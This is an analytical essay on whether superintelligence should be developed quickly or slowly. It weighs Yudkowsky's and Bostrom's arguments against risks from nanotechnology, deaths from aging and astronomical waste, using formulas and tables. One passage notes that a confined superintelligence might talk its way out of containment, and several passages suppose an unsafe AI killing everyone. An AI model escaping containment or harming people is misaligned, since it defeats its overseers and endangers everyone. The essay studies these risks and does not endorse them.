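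One reason to build AI first was that, of all these technologies, only AI could have a conscience. A Friendly AI about as capable as a person could work enthusiastically on defenses against nanomachines while refusing to design nanoweapons. Many such AIs would push research toward defense. A superintelligence could do much more. In Yudkowsky's "Sysop Scenario", a single AI would act as an operating system for the solar system and step in whenever someone tried to harm others.

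Nanotechnology would be much less help in making AI safe. A shield against hostile nanomachines would not improve an AI's goals. Nanotechnology might even make AI more dangerous, since Yudkowsky noted that an AI of roughly human ability would amount to a superintelligence if it ran on a nanocomputer.

He was right that a Friendly superintelligence would help with nanotechnology more than nanotechnology would help with AI. His point about human-level AIs is weaker, since an AI that refuses to design weapons makes people safer only if no other available AI will design them. In his own example, a Friendly AI declines to help with something harmful and tells the person to "go buy a tool-level AI" instead.

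Yudkowsky also expected a superhuman AI to develop nanotechnology very quickly. He thought that if it could predict what shape a chain of amino acids would take, known as the protein folding problem, it could order custom DNA from one laboratory, have another turn it into proteins, and start building. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of most proteins accurately, but molecular nanotechnology did not follow. Solving the folding problem was a much smaller part of the work than he supposed, because designing a working machine out of proteins is harder than predicting their shapes. A superintelligence might still be able to do what he described.

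### Bostrom's order of technologies

Bostrom turned the comparison into a general policy. On 12 May 2001, he told the Extropians list about a draft of *Existential Risks* that he had presented at a Foresight Institute gathering (Bostrom, 2001). In the published paper, he ranked eleven ways intelligent life on Earth might suddenly go extinct (Bostrom, 2002). He put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and badly programmed superintelligence fourth, with nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in between them. He ranked grey goo sixth. He offered the ranking as a basis for discussion and did not give the items separate probabilities, but he thought it would be "misguided" to put the total risk of an existential disaster below 25 percent.

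Bostrom ranked nanotechnology first among the risks because he thought a destructive nanomachine would be considerably easier to build than a worldwide defense against it. Governments would also struggle to control nanotechnology, because it requires no rare isotopes or large factories. He therefore expected a period of vulnerability in which anyone with the technology could kill everyone. A defense against terrorists might not end the danger, since two states with nanotechnology would each have strong reasons to arm quickly and strike first. He worried less about accidents, because engineers could build nanomachines that cannot copy themselves or that need a chemical not found in nature.

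Bostrom doubted that any ban on a commercially valuable technology would be fully effective, and a single breach would be enough to release a nanomachine that copies itself in the wild. But he thought people could affect how fast each technology developed and therefore which came first. He argued for "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less dangerous. In biology, for example, people would promote vaccines and sensors while delaying biological weapons. Leitl had suggested much the same approach in 2000.

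Leitl had wanted to slow AI, but Bostrom put superintelligence among the technologies to accelerate. He acknowledged its dangers but thought people would have to face them "at some point no matter what". He argued that an early superintelligence could advise governments. It would also greatly speed up nanotechnology, shortening the time between the first dangerous nanomachines and a defense against them. Developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. Bostrom allowed one main exception. If it is important that superintelligence come from uploaded people rather than from AI, nanotechnology should perhaps come first, because it would make uploading much easier.

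The following year Bostrom gave a shorter version of the argument in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. If superintelligence comes first, people may avoid the risk from nanotechnology. If nanotechnology comes first, they have to survive both. He concluded that people would minimize the overall risk by building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". Care usually takes time, and he did not explain how much delay it would justify. He put safety ahead of speed in "Astronomical Waste", also from 2003.

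Faster progress in nanotechnology brings the weapons forward along with the defenses. A single friendly superintelligence could finish the defenses first. If rival states each controlled one, however, the arms race Bostrom feared might go much faster. In the 2003 essay he expected that a superintelligence could develop weapons capable of safely disarming a nuclear power, and a state that thought its rival was about to get such weapons would have a strong reason to attack first. The argument therefore depends on the first superintelligence being friendly to humanity in general, as Bostrom wanted, and not just loyal to its owner.

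### The argument as a formula

Suppose that people will eventually develop both technologies and that either one might kill everyone. Let *a* be the risk from AI and *n* the risk from nanotechnology, with a small number to show whether the technology comes first or second. If AI comes first, the chance of surviving both is

(1 − *a*₁) × (1 − *n*₂).

If nanotechnology comes first, it is

(1 − *n*₁) × (1 − *a*₂).

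Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI carries a 20 percent risk whichever technology comes first, and that nanotechnology carries a 30 percent risk if it comes first but only 5 percent if a friendly AI already exists. Building AI first then gives a 76 percent chance of survival (0.80 × 0.95), and building nanotechnology first gives 56 percent (0.70 × 0.80).

This comparison assumes that AI is equally risky in either order, so the AI risk does not affect which order is safer. Building AI first is then better whenever a friendly AI would make nanotechnology any safer, even if AI has a 90 percent chance of killing everyone. This is why Bostrom could treat the dangers of superintelligence as no reason for delay, and why the coin flip did not deter Yudkowsky.

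The cancellation fails if people build AI less safely in order to build it first. In the example, the advantage disappears when haste raises the AI risk from 20 percent to about 41 percent, the point at which (1 − *a*₁) × 0.95 falls to 0.56. This threshold depends heavily on how dangerous nanotechnology would be without AI. The table keeps the AI risk at 20 percent if AI comes second, and the nanotechnology risk at 5 percent if AI comes first.

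| Nanotechnology risk if it comes first | Chance of survival in that order | AI risk above which hurrying is worse |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 76% | 20% |
| 10% | 72% | 24% |
| 30% | 56% | 41% |
| 50% | 40% | 58% |
| 70% | 24% | 75% |

The bottom row is close to Yudkowsky's outlook in 1999. Someone who fears nanotechnology that much should accept a hurried AI with a 70 percent chance of killing everyone. In the top row, a friendly AI does not make nanotechnology safer, so no extra risk from haste is justified.

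The limit also changes if nanotechnology affects the later risk from AI. If nanocomputers raised that risk to 40 percent, building AI first would be better until the risk from hurried AI passed about 56 percent. If nanotechnology let people upload themselves and so reduced the later risk to 5 percent, as someone with Leitl's views might hope, the limit would fall to 30 percent. In a message archived in March 2000, Yudkowsky called 70 percent a reasonable upper bound on the chance of success with AI, so the lowest risk he considered reasonable was equal to this limit.

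### The war that did not come

No nanotechnological war had occurred by the end of 2015. The 70 percent forecast failed because nobody had built the machines needed to fight one, not because of chance, as when diplomats narrowly prevent a war. More than a decade later, the technology still does not exist, while AI has advanced enormously.

The argument for building AI before nanotechnology is a reason to work fast enough for AI to arrive first, but not to go any faster. If AI is thirty years ahead, developers can spend ten more years on safety and still be first, which removes most of the reason for haste.

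Other dangers might take nanotechnology's place in the argument. Nuclear weapons already exist, and Bostrom ranked a genetically engineered germ just below badly programmed superintelligence. He expected superintelligence to help with a broad range of threats, so each year without it prolongs humanity's exposure to them. Later writers distinguish risks that build up for as long as people remain vulnerable from risks that people run once, during a transition such as the one to superintelligence. Using this distinction, *a simple model of agi deployment risk* concludes that humanity might rationally accept an AI risk of a few percent. Its author was surprised by how easily the model produced this result.

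Suppose that waiting twenty years would reduce the risk from AI from 20 to 10 percent. The wait improves the overall chance of survival unless the other dangers, which an earlier AI would have removed, exceed about 0.6 percent a year. Yudkowsky's 1999 estimate of a 70 percent chance of extinction before 2020 was far higher, at about 5.6 percent a year if spread evenly over 21 years. With numbers like his, haste was reasonable even if it doubled the risk from AI. But he was badly wrong about nanotechnology, and someone who wants to make the same case today has to identify another danger of about that size.

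### Slowing nanotechnology, or slowing both

People could also have put AI first by delaying nanotechnology. Yudkowsky did not think they could delay it for long. Bostrom was more willing to try, at least in an emergency. In *Existential Risks* he imagined a laboratory that has just built an assembler, a machine able to construct a wide range of objects atom by atom, while there is still no defense against dangerous nanomachines. He wanted governments to temporarily restrict the use of assemblers and monitor everyone who had one. If a country refused to join, he thought the others should try persuasion first and then force, including a preemptive attack if nothing else worked.

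Bostrom's view of nanotechnology fits poorly with his treatment of AI. He thought a coalition of governments might restrain nanotechnology long enough to build a defense, even though it needs neither rare materials nor large factories. If so, the coalition could presumably also restrain AI for a while, especially when the most advanced systems need enormous data centers. He had a reason to treat the two differently, because superintelligence might protect people from nanotechnology. But that is a reason to slow nanotechnology more than AI, and it leaves open whether to slow both.

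People also need not face a danger early just because they must face it eventually. A patient who needs an operation may do better to wait until surgeons have learned to perform it. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group to which Lifland belongs, accepted Bostrom's premise in July 2026 but drew the opposite conclusion. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thought people could not prevent superintelligence but could delay it until 2040, so that the world would be ready. It proposed to do this by slowing research, requiring more openness from AI laboratories and spreading power among more companies and countries.

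Bostrom's principle of differential technological development can support a delay of this kind. A reliable method for giving an AI good goals is a protective technology, like a vaccine. The principle would therefore favor speeding up work on such methods and slowing work that makes AI more powerful until those methods are ready. His 2002 paper treats superintelligence as a single technology to accelerate, so this possibility does not come up.

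### What haste does to the risk from AI

In 1999 Yudkowsky suspected that any sufficiently intelligent mind would reach the same moral conclusions, whatever its starting point, which gave him a reason to think haste would do no harm. On 25 March he wrote that he and another member, if uploaded, would do nothing irrevocable until they were intelligent enough to have "arrived at the same truth no matter what ideas we started out with". He recognized that others might worry that a Power would remain "sensitive to the initial conditions". If it is not sensitive to them, its designers cannot make it kinder by taking more care, and the odds of a good outcome are the same in 2006 as in 2050.

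*Creating Friendly AI* explains how designers can make an AI benevolent, so it assumes that benevolence depends on the design. By December 2004 Yudkowsky was calling his earlier belief in the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences a mistake. If benevolence depends on the design, a team that skips tests to finish first may build a hostile AI instead of a friendly one. In 2001 he had argued against waiting on the assumption that safety would be a small part of the project. If safety work takes years and cannot be sped up, a project racing to finish before nanotechnology arrives will be tempted to launch without it.

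Hurrying the development of AI also speeds up other projects. Yudkowsky saw an advantage in public approval of AI, because it would speed AI up relative to nanotechnology and help non-profit projects raise money. But people excited about AI will also invest in careless companies. He hoped academics would spread the theory of Friendly AI widely enough for most projects to use it. This required a theory that worked and developers willing to apply it.

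Bostrom has since tried to separate the speed of building AI from the speed of releasing it. In the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he asked what timing would be best for people who are already alive, using models in which safety improves over time. He compared superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Under many assumptions, he found it best to develop AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. According to a note at the head of the online version, he had set aside the question of how to minimize existential risk, which he had tried to answer in 2002.

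A late pause would let a project win the race and still do some of its safety work on a real system. The pause helps only if the developers can keep the machine contained while they study it. Bostrom, like Vinge before him, thought a confined superintelligence might talk its way out, and he wrote in 2003 that the rise from human level to superintelligence might take only days. If so, the developers must finish most of their safety work before they switch the machine on.

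## The deaths counted as the cost of delay

Yudkowsky's 1999 case for hurrying depended on a war that might never happen. The transhumanists had another reason for speed that didn't depend on a forecast, because people were already dying in known numbers. If a superintelligence could cure disease and aging, a year's delay would mean another year of deaths it could have prevented. This was partly why More called relinquishment unethical and why Billy Brown asked for faster progress.

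Speed had been a slogan in these circles for years. *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996) announced an essay called "Staring into the Singularity" to the Extropians list and offered readers an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to get to the Singularity "as fast as possible". Counting the deaths attributed to delay gave people a moral reason to agree with Yudkowsky.

### Fifty-two million a year

Robert Freitas, a designer of hypothetical medical nanomachines, made such a count in *Death is an Outrage*, a lecture he gave on 16 November 2002. He was speaking at a conference of the Alcor Life Extension Foundation, which freezes people after death in the hope that doctors will one day revive them. Freitas put the number of deaths worldwide in 2001 at nearly 55 million. About 52 million of these, or 142,000 a day, were "natural", meaning that they did not result from accidents, suicide or war. By his figures,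 the influenza pandemic of 1918 killed fewer than half as many people as die naturally in an ordinary year.

Freitas also valued the average life lost in the United States at about $2 million. For 52 million deaths, that comes to roughly $100 trillion a year, three times the world's annual output. The dollar figure is very rough because it assumes that the whole world had the American age structure and death rates, but the number of deaths doesn't depend on that assumption.

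His remedy was nanomedicine, not AI. Tiny machines would clean out each cell, replace its damaged chromosomes and repair whatever the cell could not repair itself. He calculated that people whose bodies stayed as they were in their late teens would live to about 900 on average. He also thought American life expectancy, then rising by 2.3 years per decade, could plausibly be rising four times as fast within ten or twenty years. Over the next two decades, it rose by only a year or two in total.

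Freitas's count supports an argument for early AI only if a superintelligence would produce this kind of medicine much sooner than human researchers would. Yudkowsky already expected a superhuman AI to develop nanotechnology very quickly. Aubrey de Grey, a gerontologist who advised the Singularity Institute, said at its 2006 summit that defeating aging would save "a hundred thousand lives a day" (de Grey 2007, *Aubrey talk on Longevity and the Singularity transcribed*). His figure is lower than Freitas's, presumably because he left out natural deaths that have little to do with age.

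By 2010 the argument had also reached LessWrong, a discussion site Yudkowsky had helped start. The essay *Why safety is not safe* blamed the lack of advanced technology for more than fifty million deaths a year. Its author thought people react to violent deaths and overlook the far larger number who die slowly and quietly. That may well be true, but it isn't evidence that faster development would save the people who are overlooked.

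### What a delay costs the people now alive

Suppose that 6 billion people are alive, that 52 million of them die each year, and that a superintelligence built today has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone and otherwise ends natural death. Building it today leaves an expected 4.8 billion survivors. After a year's delay, 5.948 billion people are left to face the risk, so the expected number of survivors is higher only if the risk has fallen below about 19.3 percent. A year's delay therefore saves lives on balance if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.7 percentage points. A ten-year delay has to cut it by more than about 7.6 points.

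In general, let *N* be the number of people alive, *D* the number who die each year, *p* the risk today and *q* the risk after a delay of *T* years. Waiting saves lives if

(1 − *q*) × (*N* − *DT*) > (1 − *p*) × *N*.

The table gives the necessary cut in risk, in percentage points, for other starting risks.

| Risk if built today | Cut needed for a one-year delay | Cut needed for a ten-year delay |
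|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.83 | 9.0 (impossible) |
| 20% | 0.70 | 7.6 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 4.7 |
| 80% | 0.17 | 1.9 |

If the risk from AI is 5 percent, a ten-year delay cannot save more lives than it loses, because it can lower the risk by at most five percentage points. Even a delay that made AI perfectly safe would be worthwhile only if it lasted no more than about six years at that risk, or 23 years at a risk of 20 percent. During a longer delay, more people would die waiting than the AI would have been expected to kill.

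The cut in risk needed to justify a year's delay shrinks as the risk grows, because a more dangerous AI would save fewer people on average. 52 million people would die during the delay, but an early AI might have killed them too, so the expected loss from waiting is about 42 million lives at a 20 percent risk and 2.6 million at 95 percent.

Cutting a 20 percent risk by 0.7 percentage points reduces it by only 3.5 percent. Someone who believes, as Amodei does, that another year or two of research could greatly reduce the danger should therefore favor waiting, even if they care only about people already alive. The case for waiting fails if, as Yudkowsky believed in 2001, safety is a small part of the work and waiting makes AI more dangerous.

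The calculation assumes that AI ends natural death at once. In a discussion under *The costs of caution*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant expected human trials and manufacturing to hold up new drugs. Another replied that if AGI came in 2035, it might still bring a cure for cancer forward from 2200 to 2040. Such a lag hardly affects the comparison. If every cure arrives five years after the AI, postponing the AI by a year still postpones the cures by a year. The share of deaths that AI could prevent matters more. If it could prevent only half of them, the cut in risk needed to justify a delay would be about half as large.

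Leaving births out of the count affects the result more. If babies born during the delay counted as replacements for the people who died, the delay would not shrink the population, so any cut in risk would justify it. Someone who cares about particular people will not accept that a birth makes up for a death.

Counting lives is also cruder than counting years of life. Many people who die in an ordinary year are old, but a hostile AI would kill children as well. If AI could add only ten years to each life, an 80-year-old would lose much less by missing it than a child would by being killed. Counting lives is fair only if AI would give the old nearly as much extra life as the young, as Freitas and de Grey hoped medicine would.

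### Extinction as a threat to life extension

Some people who hoped for very long lives drew the opposite conclusion. In *Immortalist Utilitarianism* (2004), the transhumanist writer Michael Anissimov valued an ordinary life at 6 million units and a life of 10,000 years at about 750 million. He then asked whether to sign up for cryonics, the freezing that Alcor offers. Even with a 0.1 percent chance of revival and a 10 percent chance that the revivers had also cured aging, he calculated an expected gain of 74,400 units, against a cost of perhaps 10,000 for the insurance premiums. He made a similar case for giving money to de Grey's research.

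But Anissimov argued that all such efforts are useless if humanity dies out first. He listed four threats for the following thirty years, in rising order of probability and severity: an engineered virus, nuclear war, nanotechnology, and a superintelligence indifferent to humans. His probabilities were guesses, some of them deliberately low. Still, his reasoning shows why the large benefit of a successful AI does not by itself favor speed. The longer such an AI would let people live, the more they lose if an unsafe one kills them.

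### Bostrom's risky surgery

The argument returned in February 2026 with Bostrom's working paper on the timing of superintelligence. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, covered the paper that month in *Import AI 445* (Clark, 2026) and took it to mean that superintelligence could be worth pursuing despite some chance that it kills all of humanity. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares had recently published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom answered that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it. He counted 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year.

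His simplest model compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. The average person has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumed that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of some 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that everyone dies at once, building it increases life expectancy whenever

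(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

or whenever *x* is below about 97 percent. The result depends on the size of the prize. If AI would add only 20 years to the average life, the limit drops to 33 percent.

Bostrom noted that *x* could also stand for the share of humanity that dies. In the discussion under his paper, a reader objected that, under the model, it would then be acceptable to kill 97 percent of people so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would rise slightly, from 40 years to 42. Most people would find the trade monstrous, so a higher average cannot be enough to justify a gamble of this kind.

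A second model lets people wait while safety improves. If they launch the AI after *t* years, their expected remaining life is

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*e^(−*rt*))/*m*₁.

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), *p* is the risk of launching today and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. The first term is the number of years people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see the launch, multiplied by the chance that the AI is safe and by the 1,400 years people could then expect to live. These are some of the best waiting times Bostrom found.

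| Yearly reduction in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 99% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 35.5 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

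A long wait makes sense only when the initial risk is high and safety improves at a moderate rate. If safety improves very quickly, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly improves, people gain little by waiting.

The waits are short largely because Bostrom chose a high death rate. Under his formula, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). If safety work removes 10 percent of the risk each year, that is about 19 percent, so a starting risk of 20 percent justifies a wait of only eight months. But his yearly death rate of 1/40 is 2.5 percent, while 62 million deaths a year among some 8.2 billion people is under 0.8 percent. The rates differ because most of the people who die are old. The average person may have 40 years left and still have much less than a one in forty chance of dying this year.

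With the actual death rate in the formula, people should wait until the risk falls to about 6 percent, which takes around eleven years instead of eight months. The true wait is probably somewhat shorter, since the people now alive would be older by then and dying faster. Launching immediately is still best if the risk is 20 percent and safety improves by only 1 percent a year. But on a middling estimate of risk and progress, Bostrom's own approach supports a pause of about a decade.

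Bostrom tested several other assumptions on the same case, with his high death rate and a 20 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year. If people value each future year 3 percent less than the one before, the best wait grows from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, they should launch immediately. If they are also reluctant to risk the years they already have, the best wait is 1.1 years.

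He based his advice to hurry and then pause, which he condensed into "swift to harbor, slow to berth", on his last group of models. Researchers can learn most once they have the actual system, so he assumed that safety work would then reduce the risk at 70 percent a year for 3.6 months, at 25 percent a year for the following year, and much more slowly after that. If AGI were available now, the best pause in these models would be 3.6 months at a starting risk of 5 percent and 1.3 years at 20 or 50 percent. These pauses end exactly when he assumed that progress would slow. The models therefore give a reason to pause while safety work is going fast, but a laboratory cannot use them to predict how long that will last.

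Bostrom also considered cases in which the decision-maker could make AGI arrive sooner. In one case, AGI would normally arrive in ten years, and the risk would start at 20 percent and fall by 5 percent a year in the meantime. The best choice in the model is to build AGI immediately if possible and then pause for 1.3 years. In this calculation, the only drawback of hurrying is losing the safety research that would have taken place during the ten years, and hurrying does not make the developers more careless.

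Bostrom did not present any of this as a policy. He warned that nobody controls the date of AGI, and that a badly designed pause might move the work to less careful developers or become a permanent ban. In the discussion, he added that he would defend concern for existing people only as one part of a more complicated view.

### "Now or never"

In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, an online supplement to their book, Soares and Yudkowsky call the choice between gambling on AI now and never having its benefits a false dichotomy. They would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created minds smarter than its own, but they want people to take the time to do it safely. Delay would lead to more deaths, they write, if it weren't for the fact that "superintelligence kills exactly the same people".

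This is a good reply to the 97 percent figure, which comes from comparing an immediate launch with no launch ever, but a weaker one to Bostrom's other models, in which people do wait. Bostrom could also point out that the book's proposed treaty has no end date, although its authors seem to want superintelligence eventually, perhaps after genetically engineered geniuses have helped prepare for it. Such a treaty could last for generations, and everyone now alive would then die without the cures.

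The two sides disagree mainly about the risk. For a starting risk of 99 percent, which is close to Yudkowsky's view, Bostrom's table gives a wait of 16 years if the risk falls by 10 percent a year and 35 years if it falls by 1 percent. Under his formula, people would still launch at a high risk, about 19 percent in the first case, and Yudkowsky and Soares would surely refuse to do so.

They also argue that people who are sick or dying now would have a better chance without superintelligence. Gene therapy, cancer vaccines and AI designed for narrow medical tasks could save some of them, and brain preservation might keep others until doctors can revive them. If superintelligence is almost certain to kill everyone, even a small chance of survival from these methods is better. If the risk is 20 percent, the comparison is much less clear, and they don't estimate how many people the alternatives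 would save.

Bostrom agreed that better medicine would justify a longer wait. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90 percent within five years, he thought it might make sense to launch AGI in fifty years, since most of them would still be alive. He did not estimate how likely such a breakthrough was, but in the online discussion he called progress in longevity medicine slow so far. He also thought there was a decent chance that cryonics had worked for decades, yet hardly anyone had signed up. Cryonics is a reasonable hedge for one person, as Anissimov argued, but it would help almost none of the 62 million people who die each year unless many more of them chose it.

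People also care about more than life expectancy. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström criticized Bostrom for leaving out what people want for future generations and for saying nothing about consent. He thought that at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares also pointed out that nobody had asked the sick and dying whether they wanted to endanger their families for a possible cure. A supporter of speed could reply that nobody has asked them about a delay either, but a developer who launches a dangerous AI adds a new risk for billions of people to the ones they would still face if the developer waited.

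Another reader of Bostrom's paper imagined earlier generations reasoning in the same way. Each could have risked humanity's survival for a slim chance of escaping death, and eventually one of them would probably have caused human extinction. They would have counted only themselves and given no weight to anyone alive today.

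## Bostrom's argument that safety outweighs speed

In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom took into account everyone who might ever live. He began with a much more extreme case for speed than the one based on deaths from aging, then showed that the same reasoning favors safety.

### The lives lost to delay

Bostrom argued that an advanced civilization could use the energy of stars, which otherwise goes to waste, to support people with good lives, so every year without such a civilization means fewer of those lives. He tried to estimate the minimum loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way.

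He took the supercluster to contain about 10¹³ stars. With advanced nanotechnology, he thought, a civilization could build computers around each star that perform 10⁴² operations a second. For the human brain he used 10¹⁷ operations a second, the same figure as Yudkowsky, and he expected that simulating a person's surroundings would add little. The number of minds these computers could run at once is therefore

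10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸.

If each life lasts a century, colonizing the supercluster a century later means 10³⁸ fewer lives. A century has about 3.2 billion seconds, so the loss is about 3 × 10²⁸ lives a second, which Bostrom rounded up to 10²⁹.

Some people doubt that a simulated mind would be a person, so Bostrom also made an estimate for biological humans. If 10¹⁰ of them could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³. Each second of delay would then lose more than 10¹³ lives, over a hundred times the number of people who have ever lived.

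Anyone who accepts these figures seems to have an overwhelming reason to hurry, since bringing colonization forward by one second would do more good than almost any charity. Bostrom used "astronomical waste" to mean the value lost by delaying colonization, though, as the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *astronomical waste* points out, later writers often use it for everything that extinction would destroy.

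### Why safety wins

Bostrom argued that a delay in colonizing space would take away only a small part of humanity's future, but extinction would end it. Galaxies last for billions of years, and he pointed out that people today could probably delay colonization by only years or decades. He concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

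The calculation behind this figure is short. Suppose that the stars remain usable for *T* years and that humanity has a chance *P* of surviving to colonize them. The expected value of the future is then proportional to *P* × *T*. A delay of *d* years that raises the chance of survival by one percentage point breaks even when

(*P* + 0.01) × (*T* − *d*) = *P* × *T*,

which gives *d* = 0.01*T*/(*P* + 0.01). If *T* is a billion years and *P* is close to 1, *d* is about ten million years. If *P* is 80 percent, it is about twelve million, because a percentage point is a larger share of a smaller chance.

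The argument doesn't depend on a future of a billion years. The table assumes an 80 percent chance of survival.

| Length of the possible future | Delay worth one percentage point less risk |
|---|---|
| 1 billion years | 12 million years |
| 1 million years | 12,000 years |
| 10,000 years | 123 years |
| 1,000 years | 12 years |
| 100 years | 15 months |

Bostrom wrote that utilitarians should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". The philosopher Toby Ord later generalized Bostrom's comparison of speed and safety in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. If humanity lasts a million years, which is typical for a species, then advancing all progress by one year does about as much good as raising the chance of survival by one in a million. Ord thought that raising the chance of survival by this amount would be much easier.

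Ord also questioned whether delay is a loss at all. Bostrom assumed that civilization ends at a fixed time, when the stars burn out, so starting late leaves less time. But people might end their own civilization, for example by inventing a weapon that soon kills everyone, and faster progress would then bring the end forward too. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord compares this to skipping an early track on an album that keeps getting better, so that the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer. If humanity's future ends this way, a uniform delay wastes nothing, and Bostrom's case for safety is even stronger.

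### If only existing people count

Bostrom then considered the person-affecting view, which holds that our obligations are mainly to people who exist now or will exist whatever we do. On this view, extinction is bad because it cuts lives short, and people who never come into existence lose nothing.

Extinction would take an average of perhaps 40 years from each of the six billion people then alive, or 240 billion years of life in total. Bostrom called this a large disaster but thought it roughly comparable to world poverty, hunger and disease. Someone with a person-affecting view would therefore treat existential risk as one very important cause among several.

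The answer changes if some people now alive might live long enough to enjoy the colonized galaxies. A singularity or a breakthrough against aging might make this possible within decades. Given how often technological forecasts had failed, Bostrom thought it unreasonable to put the chance below about 1 percent.

Bostrom also asked how much good such vast resources would do one person. Though he noted that Bill Gates did not seem dramatically happier than many people of modest means, he thought future technology might turn resources into longer life and greater mental powers. He saw no clear point at which more of these would stop being valuable. If there is no such point, even a 1 percent chance of living for billions of years is worth a great deal.

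People now alive could miss this future because humanity dies out, or because they die of old age before it colonizes the galaxies. A total utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible regardless of whose it is, would hardly mind the second outcome because other people would enjoy the benefits. A person-affecting utilitarian, who cares only about existing people, would mind it very much. Bostrom concluded that a total utilitarian should always choose safety over speed, while a person-affecting utilitarian has to weigh death from old age against extinction. He first calculated that balance in his 2026 models of risky surgery.

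### What follows for AI

Bostrom was writing about technology in general. He mentioned a singularity only as something that might keep existing people alive. He neither claimed that slowing AI would make it safer nor recommended any policy. In a footnote to the 2026 paper, he wrote that he had shown that very long delays "can theoretically be impersonally optimal if they lower existential risk".

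"Astronomical Waste" implies that a total utilitarian should hurry AI if doing so improves humanity's chance of survival even slightly. This is consistent with Bostrom's position in 2002, when he wanted superintelligence early because he expected it to reduce other dangers. Leitl and Yudkowsky could both have accepted the paper and continued to disagree, because one thought delay would reduce the risk of extinction and the other thought delay would increase it. Neither could then have cited the energy lost from unused stars as a reason to accept a greater risk of extinction.

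A slowdown might also cause what Bostrom would call an existential catastrophe if a temporary ban became permanent. Suppose humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving if AI development goes ahead now, and a slowdown has a 2 percent chance of never ending. The slowdown is then worthwhile only if it raises the chance of survival above 81.6 percent in the cases where it ends.

Even a total utilitarian should not wait ten million years, because other dangers continue in the meantime. Bostrom cites Binder's 2021 model, in which people should stop waiting once safety work no longer raises their chances of survival faster than other dangers lower them. If the AI risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about 30 years when other dangers have a 0.1 percent chance of causing extinction each year, and about eight years when that chance is 1 percent. Bostrom's person-affecting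 model gave eight months for the same AI risk and rate of progress.

### Do possible people count?

Bostrom's calculation treats it as a loss when a person never comes into existence. Many philosophers disagree. Some defend "neutrality", the view that people have reason to make others happy but no reason to create happy people. The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that neutrality might hold even when the number of possible future people is astronomical (*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, 2023).

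Bostrom's argument assumes that it is a loss when people who could have lived are never born. If we are neutral about this, we have no reason to hurry to fill empty galaxies, or to be careful for the sake of generations that might never exist. Only the interests of people who exist or will exist anyway count, and for people alive today speed matters.

But someone can care about future lives without simply adding them up. Bostrom thought his conclusion would hold as long as a significant part of what is good keeps growing with the number of people. Ord's comparison also works if each extra person alive at the same time counts for less, or if what matters is average well-being at each moment. On all these views, a longer good future is better. The comparison does not work for someone who averages well-being over everyone who will ever live.

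Discounting is a more serious problem for Bostrom's argument. Economists often give future benefits less weight the later they arrive, and Bostrom thought the loss from delay would still be huge with some discounting. But if people value each year 1 percent less than the year before, cutting the risk from 20 to 19 percent is worth a delay of only about 15 months, however long the galaxies last. At 3 percent, it is worth a delay of five months. Ord rejects this kind of discounting because it treats a person's well-being as less important simply for coming later. That is a good reason not to discount lives, though economists still have good reasons to discount money.

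### Tiny chances of a vast future

Bostrom wrote that even the slightest effect on the chance of colonization matters more than when it happens. He gave a similar example in 2013, which Thorstad examines. If Earth could support a billion people at a time for another billion years, there would be 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Reducing the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives.

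Critics call this kind of reasoning "fanatical" because a large enough prize can outweigh any certain benefit, however unlikely the prize is. More had made a similar complaint when he compared Joy's argument to Pascal's wager. The objection is serious when applied to spending a fortune on a one in a billion chance of saving the world, but it has much less force against a slowdown that might cut a 20 percent risk to 15 percent, since people routinely take precautions against smaller risks.

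A philosopher can also avoid fanaticism by putting an upper limit on how good the future can be. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Assadi imagine a world where a hundred billion people live happy, free lives. Their common-sense intuition is that no better future would justify trading this world for a gamble with a 0.1 percent chance of that future and a 99.9 percent chance of extinction.

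An upper limit makes the figure of 10³⁸ lives irrelevant, but the case for safety remains strong. If a civilization that starts a thousand years late still gets close to the limit, it loses almost nothing through the delay, but it would still lose nearly everything by going extinct.

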